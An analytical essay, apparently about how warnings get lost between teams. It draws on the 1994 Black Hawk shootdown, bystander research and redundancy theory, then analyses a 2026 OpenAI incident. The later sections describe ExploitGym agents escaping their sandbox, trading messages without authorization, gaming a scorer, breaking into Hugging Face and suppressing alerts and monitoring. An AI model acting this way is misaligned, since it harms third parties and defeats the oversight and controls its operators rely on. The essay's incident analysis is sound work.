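| Person on the AWACS | Duty | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Enroute controller | Aircraft going to and from the no-fly zone | Knew the helicopters had left Zakhu but did not look up their destination, and kept control of them |
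| No-fly-zone controller | Aircraft inside the zone | Nobody handed the helicopters over to him |
| Surveillance officer | Tracking and identifying unknown aircraft | Put an arrow on the senior director's screen to ask about the helicopters' stray symbol |
| Senior director | Supervising the controllers | Did not respond, and the arrow disappeared after 60 seconds |
| Airborne Command Element (one officer, despite the name) | Making sure pilots followed the rules for attacking | Gave the fighters no instructions |
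| Two experienced instructors | Helping a crew on its first flight there | One took a break in the galley, and the other read a book and napped |

The crew did not agree on where these duties ended. The surveillance staff told investigators that the controllers were responsible for everything north of the 36th parallel, the zone's southern edge. The controllers thought the surveillance staff had to identify unknown aircraft anywhere, and Air Force regulations supported their view. It was the crew's first day working together. They had done only one of the two simulator sessions the Air Force required, and some members had missed it. The list of friendly aircraft used in that session left out the Black Hawks.

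The Airborne Command Element could have stopped the attack. The accident board reported that he lacked the authority, but GAO found that the board had heard better testimony that he had it. He told the board that he suspected an Iraqi trap and was trying to form a plan. He did not think the pilots had committed to attacking, and their speed surprised him. He expected them to ask for guidance first, as their orders required. The pilots had reason to think he was listening. So he may have assumed that no attack was imminent because they hadn't asked for guidance, while they assumed he consented because he didn't object.

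Diffusion of responsibility explains only some of this silence. The no-fly-zone controller had not heard of the helicopters, so he could not warn the pilots about them, and the enroute controller thought they were still near the border. Diffusion better explains why nobody answered the arrow and why the instructors were resting, since each of those people could assume that somebody else was watching. The evidence for this is weak, though, because some of the most important witnesses were facing possible criminal charges. The Air Force tried only the senior director. He argued that his screen had not identified the helicopters as friendly, and the court martial acquitted him.

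### How the Army and the Air Force drifted apart

Snook used practical drift to explain why the helicopter crews, fighter pilots and radar crew were badly prepared for one another. On most days they rarely dealt with one another, so departing from the shared rules did no harm, and each group kept assuming the others followed the rules as written.

Enroute controllers were supposed to hand aircraft over at the edge of the zone. The helicopters usually made short trips just inside it, so handing them over and back probably seemed a waste of effort, and controllers stopped doing it. Black Hawk pilots routinely used the identification code for outside the zone while flying inside it, and they told GAO that nobody had ever corrected them. Standing orders barred aircraft from the zone until fighters had searched it. The helicopters were exempt for their frequent trips to Zakhu, but the fighter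 pilots did not know that.

The radios were incompatible too. The fighters had a new anti-jamming system that the helicopters lacked, and the fighter pilots' orders to switch it off for certain types of aircraft did not list Black Hawks. According to testimony that Leveson and colleagues cite, helicopter pilots had complained six months earlier that fighters kept locking their radar onto them, and had asked for a way to talk to the fighters.

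The operation's commander had looked for himself and thought the two services were coordinating well. He often rode in the helicopters and also flew F-16s, another type of fighter. He saw the helicopters' schedules at the F-16 briefings, so he assumed that every squadron received them. But the head of the F-16 squadron had made a special effort to get them, because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters. The F-15s did not fly that low, and their squadron leader had not asked for the schedules. The daily flying order listed the helicopters' times only as "as required". Nobody from the helicopter unit had attended the Air Force's weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months.

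Some of these gaps were easy to close once people had seen them. Starting the next day, commanders put the helicopters' flight times in the daily order, gave the helicopters radios that could reach the fighters, and had white stripes painted on their rotor blades.

Leveson and colleagues agree that practice had drifted, but they dispute one part of Snook's explanation. He attributed the missed handover to a broken computer terminal that had separated two controllers who normally sat side by side. They point out that crews did not hand over helicopters even when everyone sat in their usual seats. A working terminal would have helped only if the two men had happened to discuss the helicopters.

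GAO's findings about the fighter pilots are stronger evidence against the view that everyone behaved as expected. A week before the shootdown, other F-15 pilots had at first ignored an Airborne Command Element who told them to break off an attack. The director of operations then told the F-15 unit's representative that the Airborne Command Element's word was final. Wickson and May still did not report to the Airborne Command Element before firing. The commander thought they had hurried partly because two F-16s were due 10 to 15 minutes later and F-15 and F-16 pilots were rivals. May said afterwards that they should have made another pass.

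Drift doesn't explain the failed electronic queries either. The accident board blamed the failures on the helicopters' use of the wrong code, but a later Air Force analysis found that the fighters should have received an answer to some of their queries whatever code the helicopters used. Neither the Air Force nor GAO could establish why the pilots reported no answers.

### What the bystander experiments found

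The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané published the classic experiment on diffusion of responsibility in 1968. Each student sat alone and joined a discussion over an intercom. The other voices were recordings, and one speaker seemed to have a seizure. Darley and Latané varied how many other people the student believed were listening.

| Listeners, including the student | Students who sought help before the seizure ended | Chance that at least one listener would, if all decided independently |
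|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 84% |

The last column is calculated rather than observed, since each of Darley and Latané's sessions had only one real listener. As the group grew, each person became much less likely to help, but the victim's chances of getting help hardly changed. An organization with five such monitors would get about the same protection as with one. The samples were small, with only 13 students each for the smallest and largest group sizes. Those who did nothing were still concerned, and many were visibly upset when the experimenter came in.

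In 2011 Peter Fischer and colleagues combined 105 results from studies with more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies and when the bystanders knew each other. It may therefore be weaker among colleagues, who usually know each other, but an early warning at work seldom looks like a dangerous emergency.

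Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied 219 surveillance videos of real conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 91 per cent of them, and an intervention was more likely when more people were present. This is compatible with the seizure experiment, which measured whether a particular person would help rather than whether anyone would. The setting also matters, because people in a street can see the fight and can see that nobody has stopped it. Staff in separate departments, like the students on the intercom, cannot tell what the others are doing.

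None of this research tested people who had assigned duties, who answered to superiors or whose careers were at risk. A duty to act might make the people who have it more likely to speak, but it might also give everyone else a better reason to stay quiet, as when a controller assumes that identifying aircraft is the surveillance team's job.

### The volunteer's dilemma

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann showed in 1985 that people can fail to act even when all of them understand the problem and want it solved. In his *volunteer's dilemma*, *N* people face a harm that any one of them can prevent. Anyone who acts loses *c*. If nobody acts, each person loses a larger amount, *b*. Everyone would rather act than suffer the harm, but would most like someone else to do it.

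Suppose everyone stays silent with the same probability, *q*. This can be an equilibrium only if acting and waiting are equally costly, because otherwise everyone would choose the cheaper one. Acting costs *c*. Waiting costs *b* multiplied by the chance that all the others also wait, which is *q*^(*N*−1). Therefore

*c* = *b* × *q*^(*N*−1), so *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N*−1)).

The chance that nobody acts is *q*^*N*, or (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N*−1)). If acting costs a fifth as much as the harm, so that *c*/*b* = 0.2, the results are:

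| People who could act | Chance that each stays silent | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 4% |
| 3 | 45% | 9% |
| 10 | 84% | 17% |

One person alone would always act. As the group grows, the chance that nobody acts rises towards 20 per cent.

The model assumes that everyone sees the problem, knows how many others see it, and has as much to lose as the others, both from acting and from nobody acting. It also assumes that they all decide at the same moment without talking, and that one volunteer is enough. But the AWACS crew could talk, only some of them knew about the helicopters, and the people who would suffer most were not the ones deciding. If speaking up would hurt an employee more than the problem itself would, the model predicts that the employee will stay silent even if nobody else has seen the problem.

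Experiments have not given much support to Diekmann's prediction that larger groups will more often end up with no volunteer. Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith (2017) ran the game in a laboratory and found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as his formula implies, but that larger groups ended up with no volunteer less often. The model is therefore more useful for explaining why each person holds back than for predicting how often a whole group will fail.

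The game also has other equilibria, in which one particular person acts and everyone else waits. Naming an owner tells everyone who that person is. The owner then knows that harm is certain unless they act, and with *c* smaller than *b*, they do. This works without making anyone more conscientious, but the owner has to know about the problem and have the power to deal with it. The organization may also need to make staying silent worse for the owner, or speaking up easier.

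### Whether to add another checker

A single owner can still miss something, which is a reason to have more than one person watching. Engineers build reliable machines from unreliable parts by adding backups. In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau argued that public agencies could do the same, against reformers who treated all duplication in government as waste. If three checkers each miss 10 per cent of problems, and their misses are independent, only 0.1 per cent of problems get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

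Scott Sagan, also a political scientist, replied to this argument in a 2004 article about guarding nuclear sites. He warned that a shared cause can make all the backups fail at once, that people make less effort when they know others are on guard, and that an organization that feels safer may take more risks. NASA had taken a similar risk when it kept flying with damaged O-rings because each joint had a second one.

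If each of the three checkers relaxes enough to miss half the problems, together they miss 12.5 per cent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), which is worse than one careful checker who misses 10 per cent. But three checkers still do better than the careful one as long as each misses less than about 46 per cent, so reduced effort alone is a fairly weak argument against redundancy.

The assumption that the checkers fail independently is a bigger weakness. Suppose all three use the same display and it omits 5 per cent of problems. They will miss at least 5 per cent however hard they concentrate, which is fifty times Landau's figure. The AWACS controllers were in roughly this position when the helicopter symbol disappeared from their screens. The same could happen wherever people count overlapping checks without asking what those checks share, including in monitoring at AI companies.

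Backups can also hide each other's failures, a point Sagan made in his earlier book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and Bakx discusses in *Social Redundancy in Cross-Collaboration* (2010). Before the shootdown, crews in Operation Provide Comfort had flown more than 50,000 hours over 1,000 days without a major accident. Nobody could tell from that record which safeguards still worked and which had failed without consequence because another had worked.

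Bakx's own research gives a more favourable picture of redundancy. She studied two-person crews of Apache attack helicopters in a European air force. She interviewed six pilots from one flight and five key staff, and watched training missions. The pilots often caught and corrected each other's mistakes. However, they had similar training and sat in the same aircraft, which could make it hard for one to offer the other a fresh view. This was a small study of one unit, and Bakx warns against trusting such redundancy blindly.

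A second checker is most useful when they have different information from the first and know exactly what to check. The AWACS instructors knew how people really worked in the no-fly zone, and the new crew did not. But the Air Force had not set or enforced adequate procedures for how the instructors should guide the crew, and both instructors were resting that morning.

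## How alignment, security and policy groups divide AI risk

People who work on AI risk can disagree about what kind of problem an event is, whereas the radar crew over Iraq all knew what an unknown aircraft was but disagreed about who had to identify it. Suppose a company is testing an agent in a sandbox, and the agent finds an open network connection and uses it to look up the test answers. An alignment researcher will want to know why the agent did this. A security engineer will want to know how the connection came to be open, and will close it. A policy adviser will ask whether the company has to report the incident.

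These questions are all sensible, but the engineer can close the connection and mark the problem as fixed without telling the researcher, who might have warned that the agent would try something similar elsewhere.

### What each group does

Companies organize this work differently, and some people do more than one of these jobs, but the division is roughly this:

| | Alignment | Security | Policy |
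|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | A model pursues an aim nobody intended | An adversary gets into a system, steals from it or gets round its safeguards | A rule is missing, or nobody enforces it |
| Evidence it trusts | Experiments on how models behave and how they work inside | Access logs, and attacks that succeed | Laws, company commitments and records of past incidents |
| What it can usually order | More tests; on training or releasing a model, it can mostly only advise | Cutting off an account, a machine or a connection | In a company, little; in government, whatever the law allows |
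| Whom it answers to | Heads of research or safety | The head of security | Lawyers and executives, or ministers and legislators |

Under this division, an alignment researcher may be the first to notice that an agent is misbehaving but have to ask someone else to stop it. A security engineer can cut the agent off within minutes but may mistake its behaviour for an ordinary software fault.

Researchers outside companies divide the work in a similar way, though few of them have the authority to give orders. Their funders sometimes enforce the division. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems that excluded research on securing them against adversaries. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded that research under a separate programme. The paper also notes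 that Meta's 2023 report on its Llama 2 model uses "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, with none of the five in a discussion of AI security.

The two technical groups also reason differently about risk. People trying to prevent accidents usually want to reduce the average harm over the situations a system is likely to meet. People defending against attackers want to reduce the worst harm an attacker could cause. If *L*(*m*, *x*) is the harm that model *m* does when it receives input *x*, then

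- accident prevention looks for the *m* with the lowest *average* of *L*(*m*, *x*) over ordinary inputs;
- security looks for the *m* with the lowest *maximum* of *L*(*m*, *x*) over every input an attacker could send.

A fault that ordinary users trigger one time in a million may be tolerable on the first measure, but an attacker who knows about it can trigger it every time.

This explains a dispute about *jailbreaks*, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Some critics dismiss them because the bomb-making advice a jailbroken model gives is often naive and impractical. Qi and colleagues reply that the safeguard has still failed from a security point of view, and that a more capable model might give better advice. The two ways of reasoning differ less than they used to, because some alignment researchers now treat the model itself as a possible adversary.

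### Do the research communities mix?

Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured a related boundary between AI safety, which includes alignment, and AI ethics, which covers matters such as bias and accountability. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then examined co-authorship among people with at least two papers in the set. Of the co-author links, 83.1 per cent joined two people in the same field. A calculation from the study's numbers puts the figure at about 51 per cent if people had chosen co-authors without regard to field.

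The 83.1 per cent figure depends partly on how the study treated people who work in both fields. About half of the 4,564 authors in the network had papers that matched keywords from both. The published percentages are consistent with counting every link as safety–safety, ethics–ethics or safety–ethics, which suggests that the study either assigned these authors to one field or left them out of this count.

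According to the abstract, 5 per cent of papers carry more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields, but the results in the body of the paper are for authors. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. A few prolific authors connect the whole network, and this has little to do with the boundary between the fields. Better evidence of separation is that 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are shuffled.

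The study compares safety with ethics, not with security or policy. One of its twelve conferences was about secure machine learning, so the study may have counted some security papers as safety papers. It also covers only published conference papers, and much of what matters for a boundary failure happens between company teams that may publish nothing about it.

### Two words with several meanings

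In February 2025 Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* reported that experts agree on what AI security means but not on what AI safety means. The research literature suggests there is less agreement about security than that, since some researchers treat security as part of safety and at least one writer treats safety as part of security.

Qi and colleagues distinguish safety from security mainly by what people are trying to protect. Safety is about the harm a system might do to the world, and security is about the harm malicious outsiders might do to the system. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes them by intention instead, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attacks.

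They illustrate this with a message that Alice sends to Bob. To detect noise on the line, Alice can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation and checks whether the numbers match. This does not protect against Eve, who can change the message and calculate a new checksum. To guard against Eve, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. Both problems look the same to Bob, who receives a wrong message, but they need different tools.

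The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, which the UK government supported, uses "safety" more broadly. As Lin and colleagues point out, the term there includes preventing people from using AI "for nefarious purposes". The report defines security as resilience to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code.

If someone tricked a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon, Lin and colleagues would call it a security failure, because the person did it on purpose. The international report would count it under safety. Qi and colleagues would call the breach of the safeguard a security failure and any harm that follows a safety failure.

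The agent that escapes its sandbox is harder to classify. The adversaries Lin and colleagues list are all people: hackers, criminal organizations, states and malicious insiders. If the agent breaks into another company's computers without being told to, its developer has a safety problem by Lin and colleagues' definition, because nobody intended the harm. The other company has suffered what looks like an ordinary attack and will call its security team. Both labels are reasonable, but different specialists would handle the incident depending on which one was used.

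The confusion between "safety" and "security" can also leave a gap in the law. Qi and colleagues imagine academics who call for "AI safety" regulation and assume that it covers attacks. Officials who distinguish safety from security then write rules that leave attacks out. The confusion may be worse in international talks, because Chinese and Russian each use a single word for both.

### The renamed institutes

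The UK and US governments both took "safety" out of the names of their AI testing institutes in 2025. On 14 February Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which his department would deal with through other programmes. He also wrote that risks might come from the models themselves and that the country must not ignore them. The institute therefore still had a reason to study alignment as part of its security work.

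Kyle presented this as mainly a change of name. In his ministerial statement, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the team had always had these priorities. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also insisted that it had focused on security from the start, according to Fortune (2025). These claims are hard to reconcile with the institute's founding in 2023, when the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promised that it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, as quoted by The Independent. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned" about the change.

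In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the U.S. Department of Commerce told CAISI to test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", serve as industry's main contact in government, and oppose burdensome foreign regulation. The statement mentioned covert, malicious behaviour by AI systems only in connection with foreign adversaries' products.

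CAISI's work had broadened by late 2026. It had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after a presidential order of 29 September directed agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains that the order changed the government's vocabulary but not which technologies the law covers. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* opens with nearly the same description of the centre's role as in 2025.

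A more important change came in October, when NIST and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the practices cover agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine their operators' controls. That is an alignment problem, and the agencies adapted their advice from standard cybersecurity incident procedures. These procedures are a sensible starting point if the first job is to stop the agent, but they are less likely to help explain why it acted as it did.

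Meanwhile it became less clear who was in charge of the centre. In the spring Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage it, and by October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which summarizes a report by The Information. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. The fullest version of that story, El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, adds that the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its findings. The centre's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

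Some people thought the move might bring the centre more influence and money. It would also shorten the route from a worrying test result to someone who can act on it. Thiokol's engineers lacked such a short route in 1986. Critics feared that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. If the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether officials have done this.

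### Reasons to keep the groups separate

Alignment, security and policy staff should not necessarily all work in one department, because they have different skills and one kind of work can crowd out another. US regulators already had a risk framework for the safety of medical devices, but in 2014 they had to issue guidance to make sure that manufacturers considered cybersecurity too. Qi and colleagues warn that security can also crowd out safety, because a team preoccupied with determined attackers may reject a cheap safeguard that attackers can get round, even if it would prevent many accidents.

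Separate groups can also check each other's judgement. A presidential order of June 2026 set up classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks, and let the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside can then catch errors, and proposes independent assessors from federally funded research centres. As with the 737 MAX, outside reviewers would help only if they could examine the standard itself.

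The most practical reason to separate security from other AI risk work is disclosure. After an accident, it usually helps to tell as many people as possible. Describing a security weakness can help the next attacker, so people who find one often keep it quiet until it is fixed. *When it comes to AI incidents*, an OECD blog post that gives its writers' views and not the organization's, applies this to the OECD's common framework for reporting AI incidents. The framework has no place for facts that security staff need, such as how easily an attacker could repeat the attack and how many people already know about it. But requiring those details for every incident would burden someone who is only reporting that a traffic camera mistook the writing on a pedestrian's shirt for a number plate.

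The post proposes either adding extra fields for security incidents or handling them through a parallel process. Either way, it calls for a clear way to reclassify a safety incident as a security incident, because people often cannot tell at first whether an accident has exposed an exploitable weakness.

This proposal is good, but the path also needs to run in the other direction. A security engineer who traces an intrusion to the company's own agent has found evidence about alignment, and the usual procedure may not include passing it on. Someone also has to be responsible for the incident while the specialists work out what it is, and OpenAI's plan for a joint response process might help with this.

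## What OpenAI's teams saw before the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In the weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's incident responders twice investigated trouble that the company's own agents had caused on its research network. They let the test continue the first time, and the second time they made repairs and testing resumed two days later.

The agents were part of ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. From 8 July some of them got out of their sandbox and reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. METR, an outside organization that tests AI models, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages that OpenAI had not authorized, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

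### Who knew what

OpenAI's technical report gives the following sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Unknown |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents, which were using a shared server as a message board and as a route to other machines | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
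| 5 July | The server had failed the night before. Responders found signs of an intrusion with administrator-level control | Took the server offline, closed the weaknesses they had found and rebuilt it. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced an intrusion the day before | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
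| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about unusual account activity connected with the server | Traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs |
| 20 July | Logins that the agents had collected matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced | Told Hugging Face, blocked the evaluation and announced the incident the next day |

OpenAI published the report and a shorter summary on 26 August. It wrote in the report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the summary that they "should have". It also wrote in the summary that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident. The summary's wording is a clearer admission, and the sequence of events supports it.

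### The sighting in late May

OpenAI meant its agents to work alone, but they had been leaving one another messages since 12 May. One agent lacked a file that its training task required, so it left a note on the server asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found such notes and began adding their own. By 26 May some agents had found a way to reach the internet, partly by using information from these messages.

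OpenAI has not named the team that noticed this, described its work, or said whether the team told anyone. It says only that the message board and its significance were "not apparent to leaders" of incident detection and response in early July.

The record shows only that the information didn't reach those leaders. The obvious explanation is that the team didn't pass it on, but the team may have told its own managers, who then left the detail out of a longer update. That would be structural secrecy, like the loss of the temperature finding as it moved up through NASA's reviews.

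The team may also have seen nothing it thought worth reporting. OpenAI describes *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task as intended, as a long-standing problem that it works on constantly. Researchers who see it often have some reason to treat one more case as a routine training fault. If so, normalization of deviance is the better term, and a new reporting channel would not have helped much, because the team would not have thought to use it.

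### The advice of 27 June

The responders who investigated the alert on 27 June accurately described what was happening. They found the message board and knew that agents were using the server to reach other machines. But they do not seem to have discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the server the evening before. OpenAI's staff found this only on 5 July.

OpenAI has not published the on-call staff's reasons for letting the run continue. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so the staff may have taken network scanning for part of the test, though the same scanning by a payroll program would have looked like a break-in. If so, they misclassified an escape as expected test behaviour, much as GM's engineers classified a dangerous stall as a customer convenience issue.

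But the decision may simply have been bad judgement. If the on-call staff understood what the agents were doing and had the authority to stop them, this was not a boundary failure. The word "advised" does not make clear who made the decision, and it is also unclear whether anyone asked a researcher who knew how these models behaved. OpenAI has since promised to specify who may pause a test, which suggests that the responders' authority was uncertain.

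Stopping the run would have ended the agents' control of the server about a week earlier. But it might not have protected Hugging Face, because testing did stop in early July, and the agents got out again soon after it resumed.

### The repair and the restart

The responders on 5 July handled the compromised server much as a good security team would. They took it offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the software's maker.

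By then two groups had seen the message board, the team in late May and the responders of 27 June. The June case is harder to explain, because that investigation had taken place only eight days earlier and was also part of incident response. If the leaders in July did not know what the responders had found in June, the information had not been passed on within incident response, either from one investigation to the next or from staff to their leaders. Merging OpenAI's security and alignment teams would not obviously have fixed that. Structural secrecy fits the June case better than the May one, since the responders had at least written or said something that led to the advice about the run. It is not known what they put in their report or who read it.

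OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, and that label may also have done some harm. In an ordinary security incident, the main job is to find out how the intruder got in, close that route and restore the service. This works well when the intruder is outside and has lost access, but OpenAI was about to start more agents on the same kind of task. OpenAI also reports that the research model behind most of the July activity had trained during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. Rebuilding the server cleared the messages but could not undo what the model had learned in training.

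An alignment researcher who knew all this on 6 July might have warned that the agents would look for another way out. But a researcher asked for a quick opinion in July would not have known that probing of the surrounding systems had become more common over one of the training runs that contributed to the model. OpenAI found this only after the incident, by going back through old training records.

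The restart also depended on the assumption that the rebuilt server would contain the agents. OpenAI wrote in its summary that it had "tested and validated" the sandbox before the incident, so the original assumption had been checked to some extent, but agents had already got around the sandbox in May and June. The repairs addressed the weaknesses that responders had found, and OpenAI describes no test in which agents tried to escape the rebuilt system before the evaluations resumed.

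Some of the new restrictions worked, and three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July. But another attempt succeeded just after midnight UTC on 8 July, within about a day of the evaluations restarting, so the assumption was already false. OpenAI reports no alert about the successful attempt for the next eleven days.

### From 16 to 21 July

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day to ask whether OpenAI was one of the victims.

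That was a sensible question for a customer. To ask instead whether OpenAI had caused the intrusion, somebody would have needed to connect news about another company with the incidents on OpenAI's own network. The FBI agents who met the CIA in New York in June 2001 had a similar difficulty. OpenAI's investigators later found that earlier, on 26 May, AI agents in a separate research project had created pages on Hugging Face using other people's logins, which were already exposed on the internet. OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the July intrusion. It has not said whether the team in late May noticed which sites the agents were visiting.

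The discovery on 19 July was partly due to luck. The alert concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face, and at that point responders saw no connection between the two. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, the company might have taken longer to learn what they had done. Responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours after the alert, and during that time agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research network.

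OpenAI went from an unexplained internal alert to a probable answer in one day, because staff at OpenAI and Hugging Face could check their evidence against each other's. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face logins among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the logins during its own investigation, which had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

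### Monitors that did not cover the tests

OpenAI already had a tool that might have shown what the agents were trying to do. It monitored *chains of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, for signs of cheating, deception and similar behaviour. According to OpenAI's technical report, the monitoring had focused on staff's internal coding agents rather than on research workloads. In the summary, OpenAI added that the monitors also covered many of its large training runs. They did not run on the ExploitGym evaluations that led to the break-in.

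So coding assistants had closer supervision than agents whose task was to break into software and whose safeguards OpenAI had partly switched off. Testing a model's full abilities may require removing filters, but the test can still include a monitor, which can read an agent's reasoning and alert a person without affecting the agent's score.

The gap may also help explain why the warnings ended up with security staff. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July came from tools that monitor networks, accounts and servers. These tools can detect that a machine is scanning others on its network, but not that the program responsible is looking for a way to pass an impossible test, so the people who received the alerts had good evidence of the intrusion but much less of its cause.

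OpenAI says the monitoring system it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. This is believable but hard to rely on, because OpenAI made the assessment itself, after improving its monitors' ability to spot the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. A system should do well on the case that prompted its adjustment.

An alert also doesn't ensure that someone will stop a run. The responders of 27 June had received one, but the run continued. Monitoring can also fail because agents interfere with it. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state's lawsuit cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

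### A faulty sandbox or a misaligned model

OpenAI changed its description of the incident. Its first announcement (OpenAI, 2026), published on 21 July under the heading "Security", referred to a "security incident during model evaluation". *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a later OpenAI page, explains that the company at first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue" because it involved a break-in to a platform. The company later came to see the cause as models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. This statement is about the Hugging Face intrusion, so it is only indirect evidence of how staff saw the earlier signals.

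People outside the company were divided in a similar way. The computer scientist Cal Newport argued that there had been no rogue agent, because people build ExploitGym agents to get around restrictions and break into servers. He thought the real issue was "OpenAI's sloppiness". A post from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, was kinder to the staff. It emphasized that nobody had told the model to attack Hugging Face, and said both companies had handled the response well. That praise applies to what they did after finding the break-in, and most of OpenAI's missed chances came earlier.

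Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the intrusion a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at a task in ways its makers did not intend. The agents' written reasoning gives this view considerable support. METR's reviewers found agents that recognized the attack as outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. OpenAI reported that others refused to take part, and that a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. This variety is hard to explain if the agents were just following instructions.

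The impossible tasks also fit the alignment reading. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already worked out the answer they needed to submit. They continued because they had read that the scorer would also check how they got it, although OpenAI's version did not. METR's reviewers therefore thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. If METR is right, moving the answers somewhere safer would not have removed the agents' main reason for breaking in.

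The events of 5 to 8 July come closest to testing the two readings. OpenAI treated the problem as a set of weaknesses, repaired the ones it had found, and restarted the evaluation. The agents then found other weaknesses. This counts against the idea that a sandbox fault was the whole problem, but a security engineer could fairly reply that the repair was too narrow, because OpenAI had left the agents connected to a complicated shared server with internet access. After 20 July it removed that server from the test environment entirely, which it could have done two weeks earlier without understanding the models' motives.

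In later experiments, OpenAI found that models were more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. That suggests ordinary precautions would have helped a great deal, but it also means the models' restraint depended heavily on precautions that OpenAI had left out of its most dangerous tests.

The two readings are compatible, and under either one, someone should have heard about the sighting in May. A security engineer would have wanted to know that the sandbox leaked, and an alignment researcher would have wanted to know that agents were cooperating without permission.

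Each description also helps the company. Calling the event a security incident makes it sound like something that happens to every large firm. Stressing the model's unexpected behaviour draws attention away from the people who set up the test. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins called the first announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*.

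### Did the warnings reach executives?

According to OpenAI, the people who led the response lacked information that others had. Two later sets of claims suggest that better-informed people may have decided to carry on.

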